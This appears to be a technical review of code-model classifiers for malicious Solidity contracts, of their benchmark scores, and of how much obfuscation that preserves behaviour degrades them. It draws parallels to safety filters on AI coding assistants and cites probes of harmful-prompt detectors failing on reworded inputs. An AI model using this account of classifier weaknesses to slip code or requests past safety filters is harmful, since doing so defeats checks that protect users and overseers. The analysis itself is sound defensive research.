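# Detecting malicious Solidity with code models: robustness to source-level obfuscation, and what it implies for language-model safety filters on code

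## Malicious contracts, code classifiers and obfuscation

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together without a central owner. Contracts on Ethereum, the main blockchain for such programs, hold and move money, and some people write contracts to steal it. Researchers have trained language models to classify contracts as malicious or harmless from their text. But a programmer can change the text of a program a great deal without changing what it does, and a model may then classify it differently. The filters that AI companies place around coding assistants may have the same weakness, because they also judge code, or requests for code, largely from text.

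### From Solidity to bytecode

Nick Szabo, who proposed smart contracts in the 1990s, compared them to vending machines, and the Ethereum project's guide *Introduction to smart contracts* still uses the comparison. A vending machine releases a snack when a customer pays and chooses one, with no clerk involved. A smart contract has an address on the blockchain, a balance and stored data, and it runs one of its functions whenever a user or another contract calls it. Nobody can reverse a transaction or edit the code in place. To make the code replaceable, some developers have users call a proxy contract, which forwards the calls to another contract that the owner can replace.

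Most authors write contracts in Solidity, a high-level language that borrows from C++, Python and JavaScript. The Ethereum Virtual Machine, the software that executes contracts, cannot run Solidity, so a compiler first translates the source into bytecode, a long string of low-level instructions. Another guide from the project, *Compiling smart contracts*, shows the translation for a toy contract named Greeter, whose single function, greet, returns the word "Hello". Its nine lines of Solidity become well over a hundred instructions. The bytecode still contains the word "Hello", as the bytes 48656C6C6F, but it does not contain the name greet in readable form.

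Anyone can inspect a contract's bytecode on the public ledger, but few people can understand it, so many projects also publish their Solidity source. Readers then need a way to confirm that the source belongs to the deployed contract. *Verifying smart contracts*, from the Ethereum project, describes the usual check. A service such as Etherscan, a website for looking up Ethereum transactions and contracts, compiles the published source with the original compiler settings and compares the result with the bytecode on the blockchain. If the two match, the site labels the contract as verified. According to *What is source code verification?* by Sourcify, another verification service, verification shows only that the source matches the bytecode, and verified source can itself be malicious.

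Developers choose whether to publish a contract's source code. Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2025) found in *Insecurity Through Obscurity* that about 15% of the 50,000 most active Ethereum contracts had no public source. Some developers withhold it to protect proprietary logic, and some hope to deter attackers. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* that AI agents can now scan published source for exploitable flaws at large scale, which gives a newer basis for that hope.

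Contracts with public source are also not a representative sample of all contracts. *SCDBench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that turn bytecode back into source, drew a million deployed Ethereum contracts at random and found only 37,653 distinct bytecodes. Their median length was 2,100 bytes, compared with 6,831 bytes for distinct bytecodes with verified source. A classifier that needs Solidity source therefore works only on contracts whose developers published their code, and these tend to be longer than usual.

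### Malicious and vulnerable contracts

A malicious contract has a harmful feature that its author put there on purpose, whereas a vulnerable contract has an unintended flaw that other people can exploit. Most research on smart-contract security, including most research on obfuscation, concerns vulnerable contracts, so it helps to check which kind a study tested.

The Squid Game token is a notorious malicious contract. *TrapHunter* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as complying on the surface with ERC-20, the standard that fixes which functions a token must offer to wallets and exchanges. Hidden logic stopped ordinary holders from selling but exempted the developer's own address. Losses exceeded $3.3 million. Such a contract compiles, runs without errors and does what its author wants, so Wu and colleagues argue that scanners that look for coding defects miss it.

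Terms for blockchain fraud are used somewhat inconsistently. In a rug pull, the team behind a project disappears with the investors' money. *From Viral to Void* (2026) defines the term to include frauds that rely on privileges the team kept for itself in the contract, or on malicious logic hidden there. Wu and colleagues use "rug pull" for the financial outcome and "trap token" for a contract whose code brings about the theft. The difference matters for detection because a team can also just withdraw the funds that back a token, in which case the source may contain nothing to flag.

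"Honeypot" has a similar problem. *The Art of The Scam* (Ferreira Torres, Steichen and State, 2019) defines it as a contract that appears to leak its funds to anyone who first sends it some money, but then traps that money. The victim is someone trying to exploit an apparent vulnerability. Such a contract is malicious but looks vulnerable, so a flaw detector might flag it for the wrong reason. More recent writers also use the word for tokens that holders cannot sell, where the victims are ordinary investors.

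Attackers also deploy contracts to steal from other contracts. *SEASONED* (2025) detects these "adversarial exploiter contracts". Attackers rarely publish the source code, so the detector works from bytecode, and models that take Solidity as input are of little use against these contracts. From here on, "malicious contract" means a contract that harms its own users.

Datasets do not always separate malicious code from mistakes. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), a benchmark of real incidents, the category "access control" covers both privileged operations mistakenly left open to outsiders and backdoors that the author built in. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Intents in Smart Contracts with Pre-trained Programming Language Models*, do separate deliberate code from inadvertent flaws, and sort the deliberate code into ten categories. But their labels still rest on the source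 code. One of their examples is a function that lets the owner halt all trading. The code shows that the owner has this power but not how they plan to use it, and Wu and colleagues point out that legitimate tokens often customise the standard logic for governance. A classifier therefore probably learns to label some code as malicious because it gives the owner dangerous powers, whether or not the owner intends to abuse them.

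This limits how far results on flaw detection apply to malice detection. A flaw detector can look for a known kind of mistake, while a malice detector has to distinguish a trap from a legitimate control that may look almost the same. If rewriting code causes a flaw detector to make errors, that is a reason to suspect the same weakness in a malice detector, but it doesn't show how large that weakness is.

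### Fine-tuned models, prompted models and safety filters

A fine-tuned code model starts as a general model of code, which developers then train further on labelled examples for one task. SmartIntentV2, the detector from the study of malicious intents, builds on CodeBERT, a general model trained on programs and ordinary prose, and returns a score for each category of unsafe code. Such models are small and need little compute to run. Because they learn to recognise malicious code mostly from the labelled contracts, they can also learn accidental patterns in those contracts. If the malicious contracts in the collection happen to share certain variable names, training rewards the model for relying on those names, whether or not they have anything to do with the harm.

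A prompted language model is given the code and a plain-language instruction, such as to say whether the contract could cheat its users, without being trained specifically for the task. It can give reasons and point to a line, and it has been trained on far more code than any labelled collection of contracts contains. It may still rely on names and comments, since in ordinary code these are good evidence of what a function is for.

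A safety filter decides whether a request to an AI system, or code the system has generated, may pass. Developers can build one by fine-tuning a small model or by prompting a large one. Safety filtering differs from contract screening in three ways. The input may be an English request with no code, or a code fragment that does not compile. Nearly all of the traffic is harmless. Finally, a user can reword a blocked request and try again, whereas the author of a deployed contract cannot edit it.

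### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, define obfuscation as a transformation T that turns a program P into a program P′ = T(P) that is harder to understand but has the same externally observable behaviour. People use it to protect trade secrets as well as to hide malware. Li and colleagues sort the techniques, 19 in their count, into three classes:

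- Layout obfuscation changes the surface of the code: names, comments, spacing, or the choice between equivalent constructions in the language.
- Data-flow obfuscation changes how the program encodes, stores or reaches its data, for example by replacing a constant with a calculation that yields it.
- Control-flow obfuscation changes the route that execution takes, for example by adding a condition that always comes out the same way.

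A harmless contract that counts how often somebody has called it will do to show the idea.

```solidity
contract Counter {
    uint256 private total; // calls so far

    function increment() public returns (uint256) {
        uint256 updated = total + 1;
        total = updated;
        return updated;
    }
}
```

Here is the same contract after a layout change that renames two variables and drops the comment.

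```solidity
contract Counter {
    uint256 private a;

    function increment() public returns (uint256) {
        uint256 b = a + 1;
        a = b;
        return b;
    }
}
```

A person needs a moment longer to see what the second version is for, but the blockchain runs the same instructions for both. By default, the Solidity compiler appends to the bytecode a hash that depends on every byte of the source files, so the two versions have different hashes. According to Sourcify's *Matches*, this hash is the only part of the bytecode that changes when somebody adds comments or renames variables. A data-flow rewrite of the counter might store the total as two numbers that add up to it, and a control-flow rewrite might put the addition inside a branch that always runs. Rewrites like these can change the executable instructions, depending on how much the compiler simplifies away.

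The example kept the name increment because callers depend on it. Under Solidity's *Contract ABI Specification*, the first four bytes of a call, known as the selector, identify the function and come from a hash of its name and parameter types. The selector for the standard token function transfer(address,uint256) is 0xa9059cbb, as Sourcify's documentation records. In the Greeter bytecode, all that remains of the name greet is a comparison with the number 0xCFAE3217. Renaming a public function therefore changes its selector, and behaviour is preserved only if every caller switches to the new one. A token that has to work with existing wallets and exchanges must keep the standard names. Local variables and private data can be renamed without affecting callers.

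Verification does little to stop misleading text. Ordinary verification does not compare the fingerprint, so the guide on verifying contracts warns that a malicious actor can get a contract verified with deceptive comments or variable names that were not in the original source. A stricter check, the "exact match", includes the fingerprint, but it shows only that the author compiled this text. The author could still have made the text confusing on purpose.

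Compilation thus normalises code, converting it to a standard form in which superficial differences disappear. Tools that analyse bytecode benefit from this automatically. Yang and colleagues applied layout and data-flow obfuscation to 67 vulnerable contracts, and Mythril, a tool that explores the possible executions of compiled code, could still detect the vulnerabilities in all of them. Control-flow obfuscation was the kind that gave existing tools trouble, particularly jumps whose destinations the contract computes at runtime. The test was small and used vulnerable contracts rather than malicious ones. A language model that takes raw source as input lacks even this protection against renaming.

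### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector judges 1,000 contracts, of which 100 are malicious. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of malicious contracts that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged contracts that are malicious, here 80 of 125, or 0.64. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.71, and is high only when both are high. The false positive rate is the share of harmless contracts that the detector flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Accuracy is less informative here because a detector that never flags anything would score 90%, close to this detector's 93.5%.

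Precision depends heavily on how rare the malicious items are. If the same 100 malicious contracts are mixed with 90,000 harmless ones, the same detector still has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 5%, but it now raises 4,500 false alarms, and its precision drops below 2%. A safety filter on a popular coding assistant is in roughly this position, so a good F1 on a balanced test set is weak evidence of how well the filter would work there.

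Most detectors assign each item a score and flag those above a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If rewriting the code lowers every score by the same amount, a detector with a fixed threshold starts to miss contracts it used to catch, even though the ranking and the AUROC do not change.

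Researchers usually compute these figures on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. Malicious contracts in such a test tend to resemble those in the training set, even in their naming conventions. A model can therefore score as well by learning the names as by learning the logic.

A robustness test can distinguish them because the detector classifies each item twice, before and after a rewrite that preserves its behaviour. Li and colleagues call it a downgrade when a model finds a flaw in the original code but misses it after obfuscation, and an upgrade when the reverse happens. Suppose that after the 100 malicious contracts in the table are rewritten, the detector misses 30 it had caught and catches 5 it had missed. Recall falls from 0.80 to 0.55, a net loss of 25 detections, but 35 classifications changed, all without any change in what the contracts do.

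The harmless contracts need to be obfuscated too. A detector that has learned to treat strange-looking code as malicious would keep its recall under obfuscation, and might even improve it, but it would also flag every harmless contract that a developer had obfuscated to protect their work. If the test rewrote only the malicious contracts, this detector would appear robust. The experimenter also has to check that each rewritten contract still compiles and behaves as before, because if the rewriting broke a malicious contract's trap, "harmless" would be the right answer.

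## How classifiers that read Solidity source are built and how they score on ordinary tests

SmartIntentV2, the detector for ten kinds of unsafe code mentioned above, is a good example because its developers describe nearly every step of how they built it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the first version, SmartIntentNN, released in 2022, around CodeBERT. They explain how in *Smart Contract Intent Detection with Pre-trained Programming Language Model*, the preprint of their study of malicious intents.

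### From source text to ten scores

Both versions use the same collection of more than 40,000 contracts, mostly from Binance Smart Chain, a blockchain compatible with Ethereum. *Deep Smart Contract Intent Detection* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2022) merges each contract's files into one, deletes the comments, import statements and the line naming the compiler version, and splits the rest into functions. Deleting comments is a small normalisation step that prevents their content from affecting the score, but the names of functions and variables remain.

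To adapt CodeBERT to Solidity, Huang and colleagues trained it further on 16,000 of these contracts. They hid 15% of the tokens (words and symbols) in each function and had the model predict them. If t_1 to t_m are the hidden tokens of a function, and P(t) is the probability that the model gives to token t after reading the rest, the training loss is

$$-\frac{\log P(t_1) + \dots + \log P(t_m)}{m}$$

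The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that were hidden. In the counter contract from the last section, the hidden token might be "total" in the line that adds one to it. To predict that word, a model has to learn how programmers name things as well as how Solidity works.

The adapted encoder turns each token of a function into a vector h of 768 numbers. The average over the function's T tokens then represents the whole function:

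$$f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

A contract becomes a sequence of up to 256 such vectors, and the program cuts off anything longer. A BiLSTM, a network that goes through a sequence forwards and backwards while keeping a running memory, condenses the sequence into a single vector **h**. The last layer computes ten scores from it:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(W\mathbf{h} + b)$$

The sigmoid function σ maps each score to a value between 0 and 1. Each category has its own score, so a contract can belong to several categories or to none.

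Some categories are very rare, and a network can achieve a low average loss by never predicting them. Huang and colleagues used two remedies. One is focal loss. Let q be the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which is the score itself for a contract in the category and one minus the score for any other contract. The loss is then

$$-w\,(1-q)^{\gamma}\log q$$

where the weight w can differ between contracts inside and outside the category. The factor (1−q)^γ shrinks the loss on cases that the model already gets right. With γ = 2, a common choice, a true case with a score of 0.9 has its loss multiplied by 0.01, and a true case with a score of 0.3 by 0.49, so training concentrates on the harder one. The other remedy is a second round of training on samples with ten contracts from every category.

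### Results on 10,000 held-out contracts

Huang and colleagues tested the finished model on 10,000 contracts that they had kept out of training.

| Category | What the code does | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | lets the owner change transaction fees | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| DisableTrading | lets the owner switch trading on or off | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Blacklist | bars chosen addresses from trading | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
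| Reflect | shares out fees among token holders | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| MaxTX | caps the size or number of transactions | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Mint | creates new tokens | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Honeypot | traps money that users pay in | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Reward | pays users in crypto assets | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Rebase | adjusts the token supply by formula | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| MaxSell | limits how much chosen users can sell | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

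The headline figure is a micro-averaged F1 of 0.9279, which pools decisions across all ten categories, so common categories dominate it. The macro average, which weights each category equally, is 0.8626. The uneven label counts explain the gap. The published rates imply that about 4,200 of the test contracts carry the Fee label and only 112 carry the Honeypot label.

Honeypot is arguably the category closest to outright theft, and it has the lowest scores. The model flagged 132 contracts as honeypots, 77 of them correctly (a precision of 0.5833), and missed another 35. Its accuracy for this category, 99.10%, is only slightly above the 98.88% that a program would reach by never flagging a honeypot. The balanced round of training helped the rare categories a great deal, raising macro recall from 0.67 to 0.91, though macro precision fell from 0.87 to 0.83.

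For comparison, Huang and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with definitions of the ten categories but no labelled examples, and it reached an F1 of 0.5606. The smaller GPT-4o-mini found 92% of the labels, but only 37% of what it flagged was right. Huang and colleagues treat these results as a lower bound on what language models can do. That seems correct, because much stronger models now exist, and a model without labelled examples can only infer from the definitions how the labellers distinguished, say, a normal fee function from an unsafe one.

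The paper reports no test on obfuscated contracts. In the 2022 work, the first 10,000 rows of the collection were used for training and rows 20,000 to 29,999 for testing, and V2 kept that test set. Developers often copy each other's contracts, as the many duplicates in SCDBench suggest, so splitting by row probably puts very similar contracts in both the training and test sets, which makes the test fairly easy.

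### Where the labels come from

The labels matter at least as much as the network because they define what it learns to detect. The original labels drew on the website StaySafu and on the judgement of developers and auditors. For V2, Huang and colleagues describe combining automated pattern matching with manual audits and cross-checking where labels disagreed. They excluded contracts that remained ambiguous or highly disputed from both the training and test sets, so the test omits some of the cases where a screening tool would be most useful.

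A network trained on labels from pattern matching can learn the pattern instead of the behaviour. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rule assigns the Blacklist label whenever a condition contains the word "blacklist". A contract that blocks buyers under some other name gets the label only if an auditor notices. Training then favours learning the word, and a test labelled by the same procedure counts the resulting predictions as correct. The 2022 paper's examples of typical code show how closely names can match the categories, with setFeeAddress for Fee, isBlacklisted for Blacklist and setMaxTxPercent for MaxTX.

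Saputro, Makhsun and Musyafa (2026), in *Can Transformer Models Detect Scam Tokens?*, relied on rules more heavily. They searched ERC-20 contracts for seven kinds of scam, using text patterns and checks on parsed code, and labelled a contract a scam if it matched any of the seven. Their dataset had 60,000 contracts, half of them scams. GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT that also learned from how values pass between variables, reached an F1 of 0.9295 at telling scams from legitimate tokens. But the rules also determined the test labels, so this figure mostly measures agreement with the rules. If the rules missed a scam, it was labelled legitimate, and a model that flagged it was marked wrong.

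The models in that study received at most 256 tokens of each contract, and the median contract had 17,606. A classifier that scores 0.93 from about 1.5% of a typical contract is probably recognising templates, which contracts for the same type of crypto token tend to share. It usually receives too little of the code to follow the logic of a trap.

Two results from the SmartIntent papers also suggest that these classifiers rely heavily on vocabulary. SmartIntentNN used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a general text model that, as Huang and colleagues describe it, begins by averaging the vectors of all the words in a function, so word order within the function makes no difference. Even so, this encoder with a BiLSTM reached an F1 of 0.8167. Multiplying the vectors of unusual functions by 16 raised it to 0.8633, although Huang and colleagues concede that the highlighted functions "may not be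 inherently malicious". In the V2 experiments, replacing the adapted encoder with plain CodeBERT gave 0.8906, and replacing it with RoBERTa, a model for ordinary prose, gave 0.8962. If training on code helped the model follow program logic, one would expect CodeBERT to score higher. Saputro and colleagues likewise found RoBERTa slightly ahead on F1 at naming the type of scam. These results don't prove that the models depend on names, and the adapted encoder did beat both CodeBERT and RoBERTa. Testing the models on rewritten code could settle the question.

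### Owner powers and intent

The categories are broad. The V2 paper's examples of unsafe fees include a function that lets the owner set several fees but requires their total to stay below a quarter of the transaction. The Reflect category covers tokens that distribute fees to their holders, which the 2022 paper describes as a common incentive to keep the token. *ContractLens* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reused the collection and counted every contract with at least one label as malicious, which put 21,166 of 32,141 contracts (66%) in that class. The breadth of the categories probably accounts for much of this share, although fraud is also common among new tokens.

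Broad categories also encourage reliance on surface features. If any function that lets an owner change a fee is labelled unsafe, the network only needs to detect a fee setter, for which a name such as setFees is usually enough. It doesn't need to determine how high the fee can go or who pays it.

Better labels would help only up to a point, because a classifier can't tell from the source how the owner plans to use their powers. It may not even be able to tell which powers the owner still has. An owner can permanently give up control of a token with a single transaction, after which the dangerous functions remain in the source but nobody can call them. And if users reach a contract through a proxy, the owner can later replace the code that a scanner approved.

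### ContractLens and the search for the right layers

Miao and colleagues tried to deal with surface cues directly. ContractLens does not train a language model further. It takes an existing one, leaves it frozen, and looks inside for signals that separate malicious from harmless contracts. The tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers as input. For layer l of the model and contract x, with h_l(x) the average of the layer's vectors over the contract, the probe computes

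$$p_l(x) = \sigma(w_l^{\top} h_l(x) + b_l)$$

A probe that scores well can still be relying on superficial patterns. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that detect harmful requests in English. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on familiar datasets, but only 0% to 43% accurate on two unseen sets of harmful prompts. When the researchers replaced the harmful words in training-style prompts with innocent ones and kept the sentence structure, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the resulting harmless prompts. Probes at the first, middle and last layers failed similarly.

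ContractLens therefore keeps a layer only if it meets three criteria. Separability requires that the layer's probe reach a high AUROC on validation contracts. Sensitivity concerns what happens when the experimenters delete the malicious logic from a contract and leave the rest as it was. Writing x_cf for the contract after the deletion, x̃ for the contract after a harmless edit of similar size, and d for the distance between two normalised representations, they compute

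$$R^{(l)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[d(x, x_{\text{cf}})\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[d(x, \tilde{x})\right] + \epsilon}, \qquad \Delta p^{(l)} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_l(x) - p_l(x_{\text{cf}})\right]$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio R must be at least 1.5, so that deleting the trap moves the representation clearly more than an irrelevant edit does. The probability of malice must also fall, by at least 0.02 on average.

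Stability concerns edits that preserve behaviour, such as removing comments, reformatting, changing the compiler-version line, renaming variables and reordering functions. If x_T is the contract after such an edit, h̄ is the layer's representation minus its average over the training contracts, and ŷ is the probe's yes-or-no answer, the three quantities are

$$I^{(l)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(\bar{h}_l(x), \bar{h}_l(x_T))\right], \quad C^{(l)} = \Pr\left[\hat{y}_l(x) = \hat{y}_l(x_T)\right], \quad S^{(l)} = \mathbb{E}\left[|p_l(x) - p_l(x_T)|\right]$$

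To pass, a layer must have a similarity I of at least 0.925, a share C of unchanged answers of at least 0.95, and an average shift S in probability of at most 0.04. In CodeGemma-7B, one of the models used, layers 16, 18, 19 and 21 meet all these thresholds.

Comparing malicious code with the same code minus its trap is sensible, but some of these thresholds are loose. A layer can qualify even if removing the whole malicious mechanism lowers the predicted probability by only two percentage points and harmless edits move it by as much as four. The selected layers may do far better than this minimum. Miao and colleagues also prove that a layer passing the ratio test responds more to malicious logic than to surface form. The proof assumes that the representation splits into a part for behaviour, a part for surface form and a small remainder, but whether a language model keeps these parts separate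 is much of what is in dispute.

Within the chosen layers, ContractLens scores individual neurons. The score of neuron k in layer l is

$$S_{l,k} = |\bar{a}_{l,k} \cdot v_{l,k}| \cdot r_{l,k}$$

Here ā is the difference between the neuron's average activation on malicious and on harmless contracts, and v is its weight in a probe on the layer's neurons. The last factor, r, is how much the neuron's activation changes when the malicious logic disappears, divided by how much it changes under harmless edits. The program ranks the neurons by score, keeps those before the score curve flattens, and trains a logistic regression on their activations.

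### What the neurons add

On ordinary held-out contracts, ContractLens averages between 90.9% and 92.4% accuracy across three models. Miao and colleagues split the data more strictly than the earlier work, keeping contracts with the same creator or the same source code in one part of the split. SmartIntentV2 scores 91.56%, 78.01% and 86.27% in the same comparison. It has its own encoder, so the differences between these scores suggest that Miao and colleagues rebuilt it on each of the three models and that the numbers do not describe the original detector. The baseline results also call for some caution because three pairs of figures in SmartIntentNN's row of the CodeGemma results appear twice under different headings, which looks like a copying error.

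Information about the label seems to be spread widely through Qwen3-8B, including layers close to the raw text, and selecting neurons seems to improve a probe's scores modestly. Switching off the selected neurons in a probe lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 83.0% but AUROC only from 95.0% to 94.2%, so the remaining neurons still ranked the contracts almost as well. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed nothing. Probes on random neurons from the same layers reached an AUROC of 93.1%, compared with 96.4% for the selected ones, and the model's shallowest layers reached 93.2%.

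Studies of other malicious or flawed code have used similar interventions. In *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used 1,500 malicious and 1,500 harmless Python packages. Amplifying the neurons that favoured detection and suppressing those that worked against it could raise accuracy, while doing the opposite pushed the answers toward a single class. The size of the effect varied a lot among the three models. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026), which concerns vulnerabilities rather than malice, switched off the 20 neurons most selective for vulnerable code and measured the effect on accuracy. Such experiments can show that certain neurons influence the verdict, but not whether they respond to a dangerous operation or to a word that usually accompanies it.

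Probing a model's internal state sometimes works better than prompting it. In the ContractLens comparison, the same models did worse than chance when prompted, with an average AUROC between 35% and 44%. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates* (2025) also reports that probes separate secure from vulnerable code much better than prompts do. Wang and colleagues found the reverse for harmful English requests, where prompted models were at least 96.5% accurate, including on the datasets where the probes' performance had collapsed. This may be because small models can judge a plainly harmful request more easily than a long contract. Whatever the reason, a probe's advantage on familiar data is weak evidence that the advantage will hold on unfamiliar data.

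### Selection for stability and tests of robustness

The stability criterion does not show that ContractLens withstands renaming. Miao and colleagues chose layers whose probes were stable under a particular set of edits, so the selection itself guarantees that those probes are stable on those edits. The final detector is a new logistic regression on selected neurons, separate from the probes, and its training does not penalise it for changing its prediction when somebody renames a variable. The neuron score does favour neurons that react little to surface edits, but small shifts in many neurons can add up to a larger change in the detector's output.

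Miao and colleagues report no independent test, which would compare the final detector's outputs before and after editing, using contracts and kinds of edits that played no part in the selection. Their edits are also superficial and don't change the code's data flow or control flow. The criterion might well make the detector more robust to renaming, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

Miao and colleagues' best evidence that the detector follows the code's logic is a single case, a token called Lucky Shiba. Its functions have ordinary names but are harmful in combination, because most holders can sell only once and the owner can overwrite balances. ContractLens gave it a 95.7% probability of belonging to the Mint category, and SmartIntentV2 gave it 35.9%. The example is suggestive, but the contract contains a function called mint, and Miao and colleagues chose the case themselves.

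### Unseen categories and newer contracts

Miao and colleagues also ran two tests harder than the usual kind. In one, they left one category out of training and tested on contracts from that category mixed with an equal number of harmless ones, so guessing would score 50%. They did this for five of the ten categories, with CodeGemma-7B only. The paper does not give the set sizes, so those below are the smallest that fit the published percentages.

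| Category left out | Contracts in test | SmartIntentV2 accuracy | ContractLens accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | 192 | 61.98% | 67.19% |
| Reflect | 190 | 55.26% | 65.26% |
| Reward | 178 | 61.24% | 70.22% |
| Rebase | 86 | 61.63% | 80.23% |
| MaxSell | 26 | 57.69% | 84.62% |
| Average | | 59.56% | 73.50% |

SmartIntentV2 does little better than guessing. ContractLens is clearly ahead, but its 14-point lead is partly due to MaxSell, whose 26 contracts count as much as the 192 for Fee. If every contract counts equally, ContractLens scores about 70% and SmartIntentV2 about 60%. With the same model and all categories in training, ContractLens averaged 90.94% and SmartIntentV2 78.01%, so each dropped by roughly 18 points. This comparison is rough because those averages cover ten categories instead of five. The test may also be easier than it seems, since a contract from the missing category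 can contain other unsafe features that the detector has already learned.

The other test used tokens deployed after the release of Gemma-7B, the model family behind CodeGemma, so that the language model could not have seen them in its original training. ContractLens averaged 77.50% accuracy over three kinds of trap, and the best competitor averaged 60.00%. The source dataset has 1,201 labelled tokens, but the percentages are consistent with test sets of only 16, 10 and 16 contracts. If so, ContractLens classified 33 of 42 contracts correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 88%.

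Both tests are good reasons to discount scores above 0.9 from ordinary held-out sets. They are much less informative about deliberate rewriting, because the tests change what the contracts do. A detector that interpreted every line of code correctly could still fail on a missing category if its training had never labelled, for example, sharing out fees as unsafe, and that failure would have nothing to do with names or formatting.

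Success on newer tokens is also ambiguous, because a detector that had only learned the word "blacklist" would do well for as long as developers kept using it. The developers of these tokens may have wanted to deceive buyers, but there is no sign that they wrote their code to evade this detector, and many probably copied existing templates.

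## Smart-contract detectors tested on rewritten contracts

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of a fine-tuned malicious-Solidity classifier on contracts rewritten without changing their behaviour. The papers on SmartIntentV2 and ContractLens report none. As late as May 2026, *Smart Contract Security Beyond Detection* proposed a student project to measure how renaming, inserted statements and reordered functions affect detectors.

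The evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers have tested detectors on rewritten contracts, but those detectors look for unintended flaws or for contracts that attack other contracts, and several read bytecode instead of source. Each of these differences makes it harder to infer how well a model like SmartIntentV2 would perform on rewritten contracts.

### CodeBERT on obfuscated Solidity

Tran-Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *ContractShield*. Their system combines three inputs: the Solidity source, the sequence of opcodes (the names of the individual bytecode instructions), and the control-flow graph, a map of the routes execution can take through the bytecode. They also tested each part of the system alone. One part is CodeBERT, the base model of SmartIntentV2, which they fine-tuned on Solidity source to recognise five kinds of unintended flaw.

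They rewrote the contracts with BiAn, a source obfuscator that Pengcheng Zhang and others published in 2023. It offers all three classes of obfuscation: layout, data-flow and control-flow.

Tran-Duong and colleagues trained the model on 18,671 ordinary contracts and tested it on 4,668 others, first as they were and then after obfuscation. Their main measure is the Hamming score, the share of yes-or-no labels that the model gets right. For n contracts and L types of flaw, with true labels y and predictions ŷ, it is

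$$\text{HS} = \frac{1}{nL}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_{i,j} = y_{i,j}\right]$$

The score fell from 89.01% to 84.25%, F1 from 91.00% to 87.31%, and recall from 91.73% to 86.72%. The drop in recall means the model missed about 13% of the flaws, up from about 8%.

A loss of 4.76 points is larger than it looks, because a program that always gave the more common answer for each type of flaw would score about 67%, going by the label counts. About 92% of the contracts in the collection, for example, are labelled as having arithmetic flaws. Obfuscation removed roughly a fifth of CodeBERT's lead over such a program. The loss amounts to about 1,100 more wrong labels, but this is a net figure, so the number of labels that changed may be larger.

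The test probably understates the effect of renaming. Before CodeBERT receives a contract, a normalisation step deletes the comments and replaces function and variable names with placeholders such as VAR1. This should cancel most of BiAn's layout changes, so the loss presumably comes from the other two classes of change. SmartIntentV2 also works without comments but keeps the names, so renaming could hurt it in a way this experiment would not show.

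It's also uncertain whether all the rewritten contracts still worked. In *Following Devils' Footprint*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) left out BiAn's control-flow mode because the tool's maintainer had acknowledged that it didn't work yet. They also found that one renaming option changes a contract's external interface, so calls from other contracts no longer reach the right functions. Tran-Duong and colleagues describe using the control-flow mode about a year later, and they don't report checking that the contracts still behaved the same way. The maintainer may have fixed the tool by then. If not, some of the test contracts may have lost the flaw they were labelled as having, and CodeBERT would still have classified them because it doesn't run the code.

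### Combining source with bytecode

Tran-Duong and colleagues combined three inputs, hoping that if someone obfuscates one, the others still carry the signal. To obfuscate the inputs derived from bytecode, they used a second tool, BOSC, which rewrites the compiled instructions. The Hamming scores below are percentages on the same 4,668 contracts.

| Input | Original | BiAn | BOSC | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
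| Source | 89.01 | 84.25 | | |
| Opcodes | 86.58 | | 82.10 | |
| Control-flow graph | 80.53 | | 77.23 | |
| Source and opcodes | 88.43 | 86.67 | 84.10 | 83.25 |
| Source and graph | 85.33 | 83.85 | 81.34 | 82.20 |
| Opcodes and graph | 87.92 | | 86.34 | |
| All three | 89.16 | 86.97 | 85.74 | 87.94 |

Adding opcodes to the source seems to help. The combination scored slightly below source alone on the original contracts, but more than two points above it on contracts obfuscated with BiAn. A smaller drop doesn't always mean a better detector, though. Source with the control-flow graph lost only 1.48 points and still scored below source alone after obfuscation.

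The full system did better against both obfuscators together than against either one alone, which is hard to explain and suggests that differences of a point or two mean little. On obfuscated versions of two smaller test sets, with 1,989 and 124 contracts, five of the full system's six scores are higher than its scores on the originals, yet the paper lists a "degradation" for all six.

The paper credits part of the system's robustness to adaptive weights, which are supposed to favour whichever input remains reliable under obfuscation. The weight of input i is

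$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(w_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp(w_j)}$$

where training sets the numbers w. Nothing in the formula depends on the contract. Once training on ordinary contracts is over, an obfuscated contract gets the same weights as any other, so the weights can't respond to obfuscation. The benefit may come from the attention layers, which do depend on the contract, or just from having a second source of information.

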